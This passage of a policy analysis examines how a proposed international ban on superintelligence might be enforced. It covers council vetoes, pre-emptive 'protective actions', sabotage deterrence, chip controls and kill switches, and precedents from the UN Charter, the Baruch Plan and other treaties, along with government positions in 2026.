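No voting rule can force a government to comply. When the sanctions on Iran returned, governments including China, which buys most of Iran's oil, refused to recognize them. A halt to chip deliveries might be harder to undermine if Taiwan and the Netherlands applied it. But the accused country could keep using the chips it already had, and 10,000 of them are enough for a serious violation.

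Chips that need regular permission to keep working would close some of this gap. Al Ramiah and colleagues include such licenses among their proposals but caution that not every mechanism is ready for use. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that chip controls able to withstand a capable government would take two to five years to develop, though less secure versions could be possible within months. They think adding controls to existing chips could take one or two years if the authority already knew where the chips were. Until then, shutting down a data center will depend on the government of the country it is in.

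## When the vote is blocked: states acting alone

A government that believes a rival is about to build superintelligence might attack the rival's data center without waiting for a vote. A veto in the council could then seem unimportant, since it wouldn't protect a violator from states that felt threatened. Scher and colleagues accept that no agreement can stop a state from doing what it thinks its security requires, so their draft sets conditions for such attacks instead of forbidding them.

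### What Article XII allows

Under Article XII, any member may take "Protective Actions" against a government or private group trying to develop superintelligence, whether or not the target has joined the treaty. The Article XII from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* opens with almost the same wording.

The attacking state needs "credible evidence" that the target is doing forbidden work aimed at superintelligence, or is about to. It doesn't need evidence of the aim itself, because the draft assumes that aim whenever someone breaks the limits without authorization. China could therefore act against the suspected American data center on evidence of a single training run above 10^24 FLOP, and nobody would have to check that evidence first. China would have to state publicly which activities and equipment it was targeting and the conditions under which it would stop, but it could leave out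 the evidence and delay the statement until security permitted.

Article XII treats force as a last resort. A state should first try measures such as sanctions, asset restrictions, visa bans or an appeal to the UN Security Council. The list is open-ended but doesn't mention a challenge inspection, although Scher and colleagues hope that the council will rule quickly enough for states to wait. The article makes an exception for "emergencies and time-sensitive situations", which could cover most cases, since 10,000 H100s can pass the limit in just over a day. A drafter could narrow the exception by requiring the state to request an inspection first, and to use force only if the host refuses or misses the deadline.

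The permitted actions range from cyber sabotage to seizing chips and bombing AI hardware. The attacker must limit harm to civilians where practical, and can't use the action to take territory or overthrow a government. In return, other members promise not to treat a measured action as aggression or answer it with reprisals or sanctions. The United States seems unlikely to keep that promise if Chinese missiles hit AI hardware in Virginia.

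### A veto for the attacker

The executive council reviews each attack afterwards. If it finds the attack unnecessary, disproportionate or badly targeted, it can impose the same penalties as for any other violation. But the council has two members and decides by consensus, so an attacker with a seat can block its own censure.

Suppose the United States blocks an inspection of a data center, and China then destroys the data center. Each country can block a finding against itself, so other governments would get no ruling on whether the United States broke the treaty or whether China had a good reason to attack.

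The rule is even more one-sided if China attacks a data center in India. India has promised not to retaliate against a measured action, but it has no vote on whether the attack was measured. India could decide for itself that the attack broke the rules, but China could stop the council from agreeing.

The attacker may also control when the attack ends. One way a protective action can end is for "the coalition" to certify that the forbidden work has stopped. If the council issues the certificate, China must consent to it, and if the technical secretariat issues it, China can veto it. India could still end the attack by surrendering or destroying its chips, provided somebody verified this.

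In the book's council of fifteen, the attacker has only one vote, and eight other members could condemn it. This makes a right to attack first easier to defend, because the attacker has to expect a real judgment. A council of two would need to give the review of an attack to someone else, perhaps neutral governments that both members chose in advance.

### Self-defense before an attack

Article XII relies on Article 51 of the UN Charter, which preserves the right of self-defense "if an armed attack occurs". The Charter otherwise bans the use of force unless the Security Council authorizes it. Lawyers have argued for decades about how early the right of self-defense begins.

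On the narrowest reading of the right to self-defence, a state must wait until someone attacks it. The Lieber Institute's *When the Defender Is the Attacker and Does It Matter?* takes a common middle position, that a state may also act against an imminent attack. *Predictive Defense Systems and Pre-Emptive Strikes under International Law*, a guide from the law firm arws.cz, adds the usual conditions that force must be necessary and proportionate, but calls the legality of pre-emptive strikes unresolved in treaty law. The broadest reading would let a state destroy a threat that is still developing. The Security Council rejected that argument in 1981, when it unanimously condemned Israel's bombing of an Iraqi nuclear reactor. More recent attacks have reopened the question. Kushwaha and Jaiswal (2026), in *Anticipatory Military Action on Nuclear Facilities and the Transformation of Article 51*,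 write of a "crisis of anticipatory self-defence".

Under any ordinary reading, training a model isn't an armed attack. The draft's Article XII avoids this problem by requiring only that forbidden development be imminent, whereas the middle position requires an imminent attack. The draft's standard covers a lot of work that poses no immediate danger. By Scher and colleagues' count, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025. A state would struggle to show that bombing a data center was necessary to prevent one more.

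The case for acting early is that nobody may be able to defend themselves once a superintelligence exists, so states required to wait until an attack is imminent could wait too long. Lubin (2025), in *Technology and the Law of Jus Ante Bellum*, argues that the law on military force pays too little attention to the peacetime development of technologies such as AI, when designers make choices that affect how armies later fight. That argument is a good reason to regulate development, but it doesn't give one state the right to bomb another's developers.

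The treaty could slightly change the legal position between its members, because a government that signs Article XII has arguably consented in advance to limited attacks on its territory. Countries that never signed have given no such consent. Lawyers disagree about whether advance consent still counts if the government objects at the time of the attack, and the UN Charter overrides any treaty that conflicts with it.

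Even a lawful war doesn't make every data center a lawful target. ICT4Peace's *Bombing Clouds* (2026) discusses strikes on the data centers of AWS, Amazon's cloud computing business. It argues that attacks on commercial data centers may become easier to justify as armies run AI on them, although the same buildings support important civilian services. Scher and colleagues expect that attackers could shut down most data centers without much collateral damage, but note that many are near cities.

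### What the bombing of Iran achieved

Scher and colleagues cite the June 2025 strikes on Iran as a precedent for protective actions. Israel began bombing the day after the IAEA's Board found Iran in non-compliance, without waiting for the Security Council to respond, and the United States joined nine days later. Neither country was responding to a blocked vote. The strikes support the claim that states will act without a council's permission, and suggest that they may do so even when the official process is working.

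Murphy (2026), in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*, reports that the strikes destroyed or badly damaged all three of Iran's enrichment plants known to be operating. But they also ended inspections at those sites. Under its guidelines, the IAEA should check highly enriched uranium every month, but by November 2026 it hadn't checked Iran's for seventeen months.

According to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026), Iran declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan on 12 June 2025. Inspectors planned to visit the next day, but the bombing began that day and the visit never took place. The IAEA still doesn't know exactly where the plant is or whether it contains nuclear material.

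The United States and Israel went to war with Iran again on 28 February 2026. The first attacks killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, and Al-Monitor reports that nuclear facilities were also hit during the war. Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026) reports that in November Iran refused to discuss resuming inspections while the American president was threatening further attacks. The only site inspectors had visited since June 2025 was the Bushehr power plant. The United States was offering up to $20 million for information about the nuclear program, some of which inspectors might once have supplied.

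Iran's state broadcaster, Press TV, reports in *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026) that Iran's ambassador argued that blaming Iran for the loss of monitoring reverses cause and effect. The canceled visit to Isfahan partly supports this argument. But Iran had failed to explain uranium traces at undeclared sites long before the war, and it has since chosen to keep inspectors out of the bombed sites.

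Something similar happened in Iraq, another of Scher and colleagues' precedents. The United States and Britain bombed Iraq in December 1998 because it was obstructing weapons inspectors. The inspectors left just before the bombing, and none returned for nearly four years.

Under the AI draft, an attacker must stop once the coalition verifies that the threat is over. If the attack drives the inspectors out, nobody can verify this, and the attacker has a reason to continue. Hidden uranium takes time to turn into a bomb, but a government could copy a trained model onto a few hard drives before an attack and run it somewhere else the same day.

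### When the target has nuclear weapons

Iraq, Syria and Iran had no nuclear weapons when other countries bombed them. North Korea broke a treaty and defied the Security Council, but nobody has bombed its weapons sites since it first tested a nuclear weapon in 2006.

China would risk nuclear war if it bombed an American data center, as would the United States if it bombed a Chinese one. Either government might accept that risk if it was certain that the other was days away from superintelligence, but would be much less likely to do so over a disputed satellite image or a training run slightly above the limit. Acting alone therefore works best against countries that have no veto anyway. Nuclear weapons largely protect the five permanent members of the Security Council, along with India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea.

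*Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, is more optimistic. It describes a scenario in which the leaders of the United States, China, Russia and other powers make clear that they will treat any attempt to build superintelligence as a threat to their lives. Even a leader who didn't share their fear probably wouldn't defy them. That is plausible for a smaller country facing all of them at once, but it doesn't explain what happens if one of the enforcers cheats.

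### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

Some writers think even great powers could restrain each other. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang call their version of this idea mutual assured AI malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Their premise, as Wildeford summarizes it in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, is that the first country with superintelligence could gain a decisive advantage even over rivals with nuclear weapons. According to Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, they expect rivals to fear for their survival and to use cyberattacks, or even strikes on data centers and power supplies, to stop a country from reaching superintelligence. If every government expects such attacks, none has much to gain from trying.

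If this is right, a veto in the council would matter less, because the United States would have to fear Chinese sabotage however the council voted. Cyberattacks are less likely than bombs to start a war. Stuxnet, a computer worm reportedly created by the United States and Israel, destroyed many of Iran's centrifuges around 2010, and IAEA inspectors kept visiting the plant. Iran kept enriching uranium, so the sabotage only delayed the program.

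The threat works only if each side can see what the other is doing. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists this as a condition for stability, along with each side's ability to carry out the sabotage, and suggests that governments could improve both. Inspections are one of the best ways to improve visibility. A veto over inspections would therefore weaken this deterrence, because China has to find out about the secret data center in time to sabotage it.

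It is also unclear which activities would provoke an attack. AI Frontiers' *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* defends the strategy but concedes that most people don't yet see building superintelligence as a grave escalation. It predicts that attitudes will change as governments recognize the danger. A treaty could help by setting an agreed limit, but the 10^24 FLOP limit is so low that a threat to risk war over it would be hard to believe. Each government would probably have a higher limit in mind, which its rival would have to guess.

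Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND, an American research institute, object that threatening sabotage is "unilateral and coercive". AI Frontiers replies that the country seeking total dominance is the coercive one, and that its rival is only defending itself. Both descriptions could be accurate, but a government under threat may still move its project underground or spread it over many sites, which would make sabotage harder.

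The most worrying possibility is that a government attacks because it fears losing the nuclear balance. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) describes concerns that a superintelligence could find an enemy's submarines and mobile missile launchers, or build an impenetrable missile defense. A government that believed this might prefer to fight while its own weapons were still effective. The paper adds that not all analysts are so worried, but a government might act on the belief even if it was mistaken.

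### Sanctions, chips and kill switches

Governments can also respond without force. Any group of countries can impose sanctions without a council vote, as Western governments did against Russia in 2022. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that sanctions didn't stop North Korea from building nuclear weapons. Sanctions also tend to work slowly, and a large illegal training run might take only four months.

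Refusing to supply chips is more directly useful, because it limits future violations even if it comes too late to stop the current one. The United States already does this to China. China can't do the same to the United States, but it can restrict exports of rare earths, which manufacturers need for magnets and electronics. It refines most of the world's supply, and its export restrictions in 2025 helped bring the United States to a trade truce. Smaller countries have less leverage and more to lose, so they would probably wait for others to act first.

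The two-member draft also gives a member whose inspection is blocked some legal ways to retaliate. The technical secretariat must approve every transfer of AI chips, including transfers within one country, and each council member can veto the secretariat's decisions. If the United States refused an inspection, China could block chip deliveries to every American data center until the inspectors got in. China's inspectors could also refuse to approve supervised training runs in the United States. American companies that had done nothing wrong would then have good reason to lobby their government to open the site. But a secret data center could keep using the chips it already had, and the United States could block deliveries and training runs in China in return.

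Scher and colleagues mention two stronger options for members worried that another might leave the treaty, and both could also help when a vote is blocked. The United States and China could install kill switches in each other's declared clusters, so that either could permanently shut down the other's chips. They could also keep important AI hardware in third countries, which could confiscate it from a violator. Either arrangement would let China punish the United States without a missile strike. Neither would cover undeclared American data centers, which China would still need inspectors to find.

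## Would the great powers join without a veto?

Sanctions and sabotage are least effective against the United States and China, so a ban needs both governments to join willingly. Either might refuse if other members could outvote it. But if both had vetoes, each would have less reason to believe the other was complying.

### What a veto is worth

Posner and Sykes (2014), in *Voting Rules in International Organizations*, weigh voting rules by two costs. Decision costs are the time and effort needed to get enough members to agree. Exploitation costs fall on members that lose a vote and must accept the result. In a passage that Forethought quotes, they explain that a higher threshold increases decision costs and reduces exploitation costs. For an AI ban, decision costs include any progress an illegal training run makes while the council debates.

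Suppose a government values other countries' restraint at 10 and counts its own restraint as a loss of 6. It also fears that rivals will outvote it, perhaps to order an inspection that is really meant to steal secrets, and it counts this risk as a loss of 5. Joining is worth 10 − 6 − 5 = −1, so the government stays out.

Now suppose every major power has a veto. The government can no longer be outvoted, but its rivals can cheat and then block the inspection. If the government expects 70 percent of the promised restraint, joining is worth 7 − 6 = +1, and it joins. If it expects only 50 percent, joining is worth 5 − 6 = −1, and it stays out. The break-even point is 60 percent.

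More generally, this government joins when:

10p − 6 − r > 0

A government deciding whether to join would weigh how much of the promised restraint it expects from others against the loss it expects from being outvoted. Its own veto reduces that loss, while its rivals' vetoes reduce the restraint it can expect, so each government would like to be the only one with a veto. The United States and China would both see this, so probably either both would have a veto or neither would.

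The example also assumes that staying out is worth 0, but the true value could be higher or lower. If the others would stop anyway, a government that stayed out would benefit from their restraint without accepting any limits itself. If it expected staying out to lead to a race that ends in disaster, staying out might be worth −4, and it would join without a veto even though joining is worth −1. A government's view of how dangerous superintelligence is could therefore matter more than the voting rule.

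Posner and Sykes think all the major voting systems are unsatisfactory, and suggest a new one called quadratic voting. Members buy votes at a total price that rises with the square of the number they buy, so one vote costs 1 unit and ten votes cost 100. This lets members show how strongly they feel. It would work badly for findings of non-compliance, because the accused member usually cares most about the result and could buy enough votes to clear itself. Posner and Sykes concede that the system may be too unusual for anyone to adopt soon.

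### San Francisco, 1945

The best-known case of great powers insisting on a veto is the San Francisco conference, where 50 countries wrote the UN Charter. Australia's foreign minister, Herbert Evatt, led an attempt to remove the veto from the peaceful settlement of disputes. His amendment lost 20 to 10, with 15 abstentions. Tom Connally, a senator in the American delegation, tore up his copy of the Charter after telling the smaller countries that they could go home and report that they had defeated the veto, but would also have to report that they had torn up the Charter.

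Connally's threat was believable because the Senate had kept the United States out of the League of Nations a generation earlier. But the League also shows that a veto doesn't guarantee that a great power will join. Most decisions of the League's council needed unanimity, so the United States could have blocked them, except in its own disputes. Senators objected most to a promise to defend other members against attack. The council could only advise on how to keep that promise, and the United States could have vetoed the advice, but this didn't reassure them.

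At the 1945 San Francisco conference that drafted the UN Charter, the Soviet Union claimed a veto over whether the Security Council could even discuss a dispute. The United States refused, and Stalin gave way in June. The Soviet Union still joined the United Nations, where it could veto any action but could not block discussion of its conduct. Negotiators of an AI treaty might seek a similar concession on inspections, but inspections are much more intrusive than debate.

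### The Baruch Plan

A year later the United States asked the Soviet Union to give up its veto over punishment as well. Baruch's plan would have created an authority with wide rights of inspection to own or manage every dangerous stage of atomic energy, from uranium mines to fuel plants. The United States would have given up its bombs only after the controls were working.

Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet representative, replied five days after Baruch's speech with a plan that reversed Baruch's order of steps. Governments would first ban atomic weapons and destroy existing bombs within three months, then punish violations under their own laws. The Security Council would keep its veto. In July Gromyko rejected the American plan outright.

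The two sides later moved a little closer on inspections. In December 1946 the Soviet foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, said the veto wouldn't apply to the daily work of international inspectors. He still defended a veto over punishment, and nobody tested how much access the inspectors would have had. On 30 December the UN's Atomic Energy Commission approved the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The plan went no further without Soviet support.

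Some American officials thought the demand to give up the veto over punishment was a mistake. Dean Acheson, whose committee had overseen an earlier version of the plan, thought a promise of punishment would add little, because a serious violation by a great power would lead to a crisis whatever the treaty said. He also expected the demand to make Soviet agreement less likely.

Dropping the demand might not have saved the plan. The Soviet Union was already building its own bomb, which it tested in 1949. Under Baruch's plan, it would have stopped that work and opened its territory to inspectors while the United States kept its weapons for an unspecified time. In terms of the example, the Soviet government expected to gain little from joining and lose a lot by restraining itself, so it might have expected to be worse off even with r removed. The Baruch Plan is good evidence that a great power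 will object to losing its veto, but weaker evidence that the veto alone made the plan fail.

### Joining the Chemical Weapons Convention

The Chemical Weapons Convention is the best evidence that great powers can accept intrusive inspections without a veto. The United States, Russia and China all joined it in 1997, although none of them can veto an inspection or a finding.

But they gave up much less by joining than they would under an AI ban. Chemical weapons add little to the strength of a country with nuclear weapons, and the United States and the Soviet Union had already agreed in 1990 to destroy most of theirs. The three countries could also expect seats on the executive council, because the rules favor countries with large chemical industries. Governments expect advanced AI, by contrast, to make them richer and stronger.

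The United States also kept a veto through a 1998 law that lets the president refuse a challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention if it might threaten national security. The convention has no such exception, so a refusal would probably break it. An AI treaty could face the same problem if Congress passed a similar law after the United States joined. The other members could make such a law grounds for suspending chip deliveries, and should agree on this before anyone ratifies.

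### The Seabed Authority and the International Criminal Court

The International Seabed Authority regulates mining on the ocean floor beyond any country's waters. *Voting rules in international organizations*, by Posner, lists it among the bodies that use some kind of supermajority rule. President Reagan refused to sign the treaty establishing it when countries finished the text in 1982. He objected that the United States would have too little influence over decisions, that companies would have to share their mining technology, and that later amendments could bind the United States without its consent.

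In 1994 negotiators met most of these objections. They guaranteed the United States a seat on the authority's 36-member council if it joined, and divided the council into groups. A substantive decision now needs two-thirds of the votes and fails if most members of any group oppose it. The United States would sit in a group of four large mineral consumers and would need the support of two other members to block a decision. The negotiators also dropped the requirement to share technology.

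Germany, Japan, Britain and France joined over the next few years, as did China and Russia. Better voting rules may have helped to bring in the Europeans, but the technology rules changed at the same time, so it's hard to separate their effects. The two changes together weren't enough to bring in the United States. The full Senate has never voted on the treaty, whose opponents now object to paying royalties and to giving any international body authority over American companies.

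The International Criminal Court is a clearer case of a dispute over a veto. An early draft of its statute required the Security Council's permission to prosecute cases arising from situations the Council was already handling, so any permanent member could have blocked such a prosecution. Under the final statute, the prosecutor can proceed unless the Council votes to suspend a case for a year. Before the 1998 negotiations in Rome, Senator Jesse Helms warned that a treaty without an American veto would be "dead on arrival" in the Senate.

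The United States and China voted against the Rome Statute, which created the International Criminal Court. Russia signed it but never ratified it, and withdrew its signature in 2016. Britain and France joined without a veto, though France initially used a clause that let new members refuse the court's jurisdiction over war crimes by their nationals for seven years.

The American objections went beyond the Security Council's role. The court can prosecute Americans for crimes committed in a member's territory even though the United States isn't a member, and American officials worried about soldiers stationed abroad. The prosecutor can also start an investigation without a request from any government. Changing how members vote wouldn't have addressed these concerns, because the judges and the prosecutor decide the cases. Only a power to block prosecutions might have addressed them, but it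 would have ruined the court for most of its supporters.

| Treaty or plan | Could one great power block enforcement against itself? | United States | Soviet Union or Russia | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| League of Nations | No, but it could block most other decisions | Stayed out | Joined in 1934 | Joined |
| UN Charter | Yes | Joined | Joined | Joined |
| Baruch Plan | No | Proposed it | Abstained | Voted for it |
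| Seabed Authority | No | Stayed out | Joined | Joined |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | No | Joined | Joined | Joined |
| International Criminal Court | No | Stayed out | Stayed out | Stayed out |

The lack of a veto doesn't predict which countries joined. The obligations a treaty places on a country seem to matter at least as much. Nationalist China voted for the Baruch Plan, but it was an American ally and had no bomb program to give up.

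### What data on 266 organizations can show

A few famous cases could mislead, so a larger sample is useful. *Balancing design objectives* (Blake and Payton 2015) records the original voting rules of 266 international organizations founded between 1944 and 2005, and sorts the rules into unanimity, majority voting with equal votes, and weighted voting. Majority voting was the most common.

Security organizations were much more likely to choose unanimity. In Blake and Payton's model, an organization with about 15 founders that dealt with neither security nor economics had about a one-in-four chance of choosing unanimity. Making it a security organization raised that probability by 48 percentage points. A major power among the founders made weighted voting 8 points more likely.

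The number of founding members also mattered. With five founders, the predicted chance of unanimity was about 50 percent. With more than 40, it was close to zero, and the chance of majority voting was over 90 percent. Blake and Payton's explanation is that a large organization with a veto for everyone would rarely decide anything. If an AI ban were open to every country, the organization's size would make majority voting more likely, but its security role would make it less likely. The Chemical Weapons Convention also dealt with security and had a large membership, and its members chose majority voting.

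These figures can't show that great powers stay out when they lack a veto. The data cover only organizations that governments founded, so they leave out any plan that failed because it lacked a veto, as the Baruch Plan may have. Security organizations might also choose unanimity because they are often alliances, whose members have to fight together. That reason wouldn't apply to a body that inspects its own members.

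Blake and Payton also recorded only one rule for each organization, the one its highest body used for ordinary business. Their data would therefore not show whether an organization lets a majority order inspections but requires unanimity for something else. They also have no separate category for consensus. *What Consensus?* (Gould 2016) examined 219 organizations and found a widespread and abrupt increase in the use of consensus. Members of an organization with a majority rule on paper may therefore bargain a good deal to avoid a vote.

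There is a theoretical reason to expect vetoes in any treaty that nobody can enforce. In *Self Enforcing Voting in International Organizations*, Maggi and Morelli model countries that can ignore a decision if they lose the vote. They find that unanimity is the best rule in a wide range of conditions, because members have less reason to ignore a decision they accepted. Majority voting does better when members usually want the same thing, which is not the case for the United States and China.

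The argument is strongest for decisions that the losing side has to carry out. China can't make the United States close a data center by outvoting it. But other countries can publish a finding or stop selling chips without American cooperation, so a majority vote on those measures could still have an effect.

### Where governments stood in late 2026

The Security Council held its first meeting on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI on 23 September 2026. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, warned that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", as the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) records. The News International's *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders* (2026) reports that the United States rejects international controls on AI.

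Company leaders asked for more than the American government was offering. According to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026), Anthropic's Dario Amodei proposed narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons, along with ways for states to verify what frontier systems can do. A narrow agreement would require the great powers to give up much less than a ban on superintelligence would, so they might accept it with weaker protections for themselves. It could also give them some practice with inspections.

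Xinhua reports that Kratsios told the Council that rapid progress in frontier AI was no reason to pause. Russia's deputy representative said that each state should decide its own controls and that dialogue between governments should rest on consensus. Both positions are hard to reconcile with a body that could order inspections by majority vote.

China sounded more favorable. In remarks published by Xinhua, its ambassador, Fu Cong, called for a global framework with broad agreement and the UN as the main channel. He also wanted humans to keep the final say over military uses of AI. But he defended each country's right to choose its own AI technology, and he didn't propose a ban or offer to accept majority decisions about Chinese data centers. Supporting the UN is fairly safe for China because it has a veto in the Security Council.

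Later that week President Trump and Xi Jinping met in Washington. Wu (2026) reports in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* that they agreed on a channel for handling AI incidents and planned a dialogue on AI for November. The White House called the dialogue the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", according to Berkowitz (2026) in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. The agreement set no limits on AI development.

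Trump showed little interest in going further. *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety* (Gold, 2026) contrasts Xi's position with Trump's call to leave AI "exactly where it is". A week after the summit, The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026) reported that he had turned down proposals for closer cooperation and instead announced a voluntary accord with leaders of six American technology companies.

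Trump and Xi also agreed in Shenzhen in November on the principle that AI shouldn't launch major military strikes on its own. Udinmwen notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) that neither side has explained how this will work.

The United States currently objects to international control of AI in general, and a veto wouldn't answer that objection. If the government in the example put the loss from its own restraint at 12 instead of 6, joining would leave it worse off even if it had a veto and everyone else complied perfectly. The voting rule becomes important only once both governments think the benefits of a ban could outweigh what they would give up. That could happen quickly after a serious accident, leaving negotiators little time to invent a new rule.

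### China's own AI organization has no veto

China has already accepted majority voting in one AI organization. On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed the agreement to create the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which China had proposed the year before. According to Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law, all members sit on a council, which first tries to reach consensus. If that fails, two-thirds of the members present and voting can decide, as long as two-thirds of all members attend.

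Magliveras calculates that 13 of the 29 signatories could carry a decision. The correct figure is 14 if everyone present votes, because the smallest quorum is 20 and two-thirds of 20 is 13⅓. Abstentions could lower it. SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* lists 37 members, including Russia but not the United States. If all 37 voted, it would take 25 votes to pass a decision and 13 to block one, so China couldn't block one alone.

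WAICO's two-thirds vote is a useful but weak precedent. The organization deals only with civilian AI, and its listed functions include training, shared standards and scientific cooperation. It has no mandate to inspect data centers. China also founded the organization, hosts it in Shanghai and has friendly relations with most of its members, so it has little reason to fear losing a vote. An American negotiator could still ask why China accepts a two-thirds vote there but not in a ban authority, and the answer might show what protection China wants.

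### Keeping a veto over force and amendments

One possible compromise would let each great power veto the use of force and changes to the treaty, but not inspections or findings. This is close to what the Soviet Union accepted in 1945 and 1946.

Suppose this protection reduces the harm of being outvoted from 5 to 2. The government in the example then joins if it expects more than 80 percent of the promised restraint, because at 80 percent its net gain is 8 − 6 − 2 = 0. It needed only 60 percent when everyone had a full veto. The compromise therefore works only if inspections that nobody can block raise the compliance the government expects by more than 20 percentage points. They might well do so for large data centers, but are less likely to for projects spread over many small sites.

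The two MIRI-style drafts give members the right to attack first. A veto over force would mean little if members kept that right, so the treaty would have to drop it. Members would also have to decide whether the veto should cover sanctions. If each power could veto sanctions, a violator would face only embarrassment and whatever other governments chose to do on their own.

### Vetoes that expire

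Another compromise would give the great powers vetoes for the first few years, while they learned whether to trust the inspectors. France's seven-year exemption at the International Criminal Court worked roughly like this, and France gave it up early, in 2008.

The European Economic Community had more trouble ending national vetoes. Its founding treaty provided for more majority voting from 1966. France boycotted the council from mid-1965, partly to prevent this, and returned only after the other five members agreed to keep looking for unanimity when a country's very important interests were at stake. In practice, governments kept a veto for many years after it was due to disappear. The United States or China could threaten a similar boycott when its veto in an AI authority was about to end.

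If superintelligence is only a few years away, a temporary veto would also protect violators in the years when the ban matters most.

Letting each use of a veto expire would be safer. A government could, for example, delay an inspection for a week to remove military secrets from the site, and then the inspectors would enter. A week is about 6 percent of a four-month training run, so the run would be far from finished. The host could still use the week to copy a model or alter records. Inspectors could reduce this risk by sealing the exits and watching the site's power supply while they waited.

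### Waiting for both powers to ratify

A treaty could also require both the United States and China to ratify it before the ban takes effect. This would address the real fear that one would have to stop while the other continued, without giving any country a veto over enforcement. It would also prevent either country from staying out and benefiting from the other's restraint.

Requiring two named countries to ratify the treaty before it takes effect gives each of them a veto over whether it ever does. The nuclear test-ban treaty shows the danger. It needs ratification by 44 named countries and still isn't in force three decades after it opened for signature. An AI treaty would need far fewer ratifications, but from the two governments most likely to hesitate.

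The Chemical Weapons Convention, by contrast, could enter into force once any 65 countries ratified it, and they did so without waiting for the great powers. That put pressure on the United States, which would have had no part in running the new organization and would have faced limits on its chemical trade if it stayed out. The Senate approved the convention five days before it took effect. WAICO needs only three ratifications. A low threshold makes sense when members gain from starting early, but a country that gave up AI development before its rivals could lose a great deal.

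The two approaches can be combined. Members could set up the inspectorate, share information about chips, and run practice inspections as soon as a few countries had ratified, but the limits on training would take effect only once both powers had also ratified.

### A right to leave

A government that keeps losing votes can withdraw as a last resort. Governments can accept majority decisions more easily if they can leave before those decisions do them too much harm. Organizations that use majority or weighted voting are more likely to have an exit clause than those that require unanimity.

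The notice period determines how much protection this gives. Members can leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty after three months' notice, and WAICO after at least a year. With only three months' notice, a government that received an unwelcome inspection order could announce its departure, refuse the inspection until the notice expired, and then train any AI system it wanted. Its rivals would have to resume from where the ban had stopped them, so any work it had done in secret would give it a lead.

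A long notice period reduces that lead, but only helps if inspections continue throughout. The treaty could also let open cases continue after a member leaves. The International Criminal Court does this for crimes committed while a country was still a member. The Philippines left in 2019, but in March 2025 its police arrested former president Rodrigo Duterte on the court's warrant for killings during his anti-drug campaign before the withdrawal. They did so because a later Philippine government was willing to cooperate, and no AI authority could count on that from the United States or China.

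Other members could protect themselves better by preparing for a departure. If one great power gave notice, the treaty could require members to stop sending it chips immediately and allow the other great power to prepare to resume training on the day the withdrawal took effect. The departing government would then gain little from leaving unless it had already cheated, so even a treaty with a generous right to leave needs inspections that no government can block.
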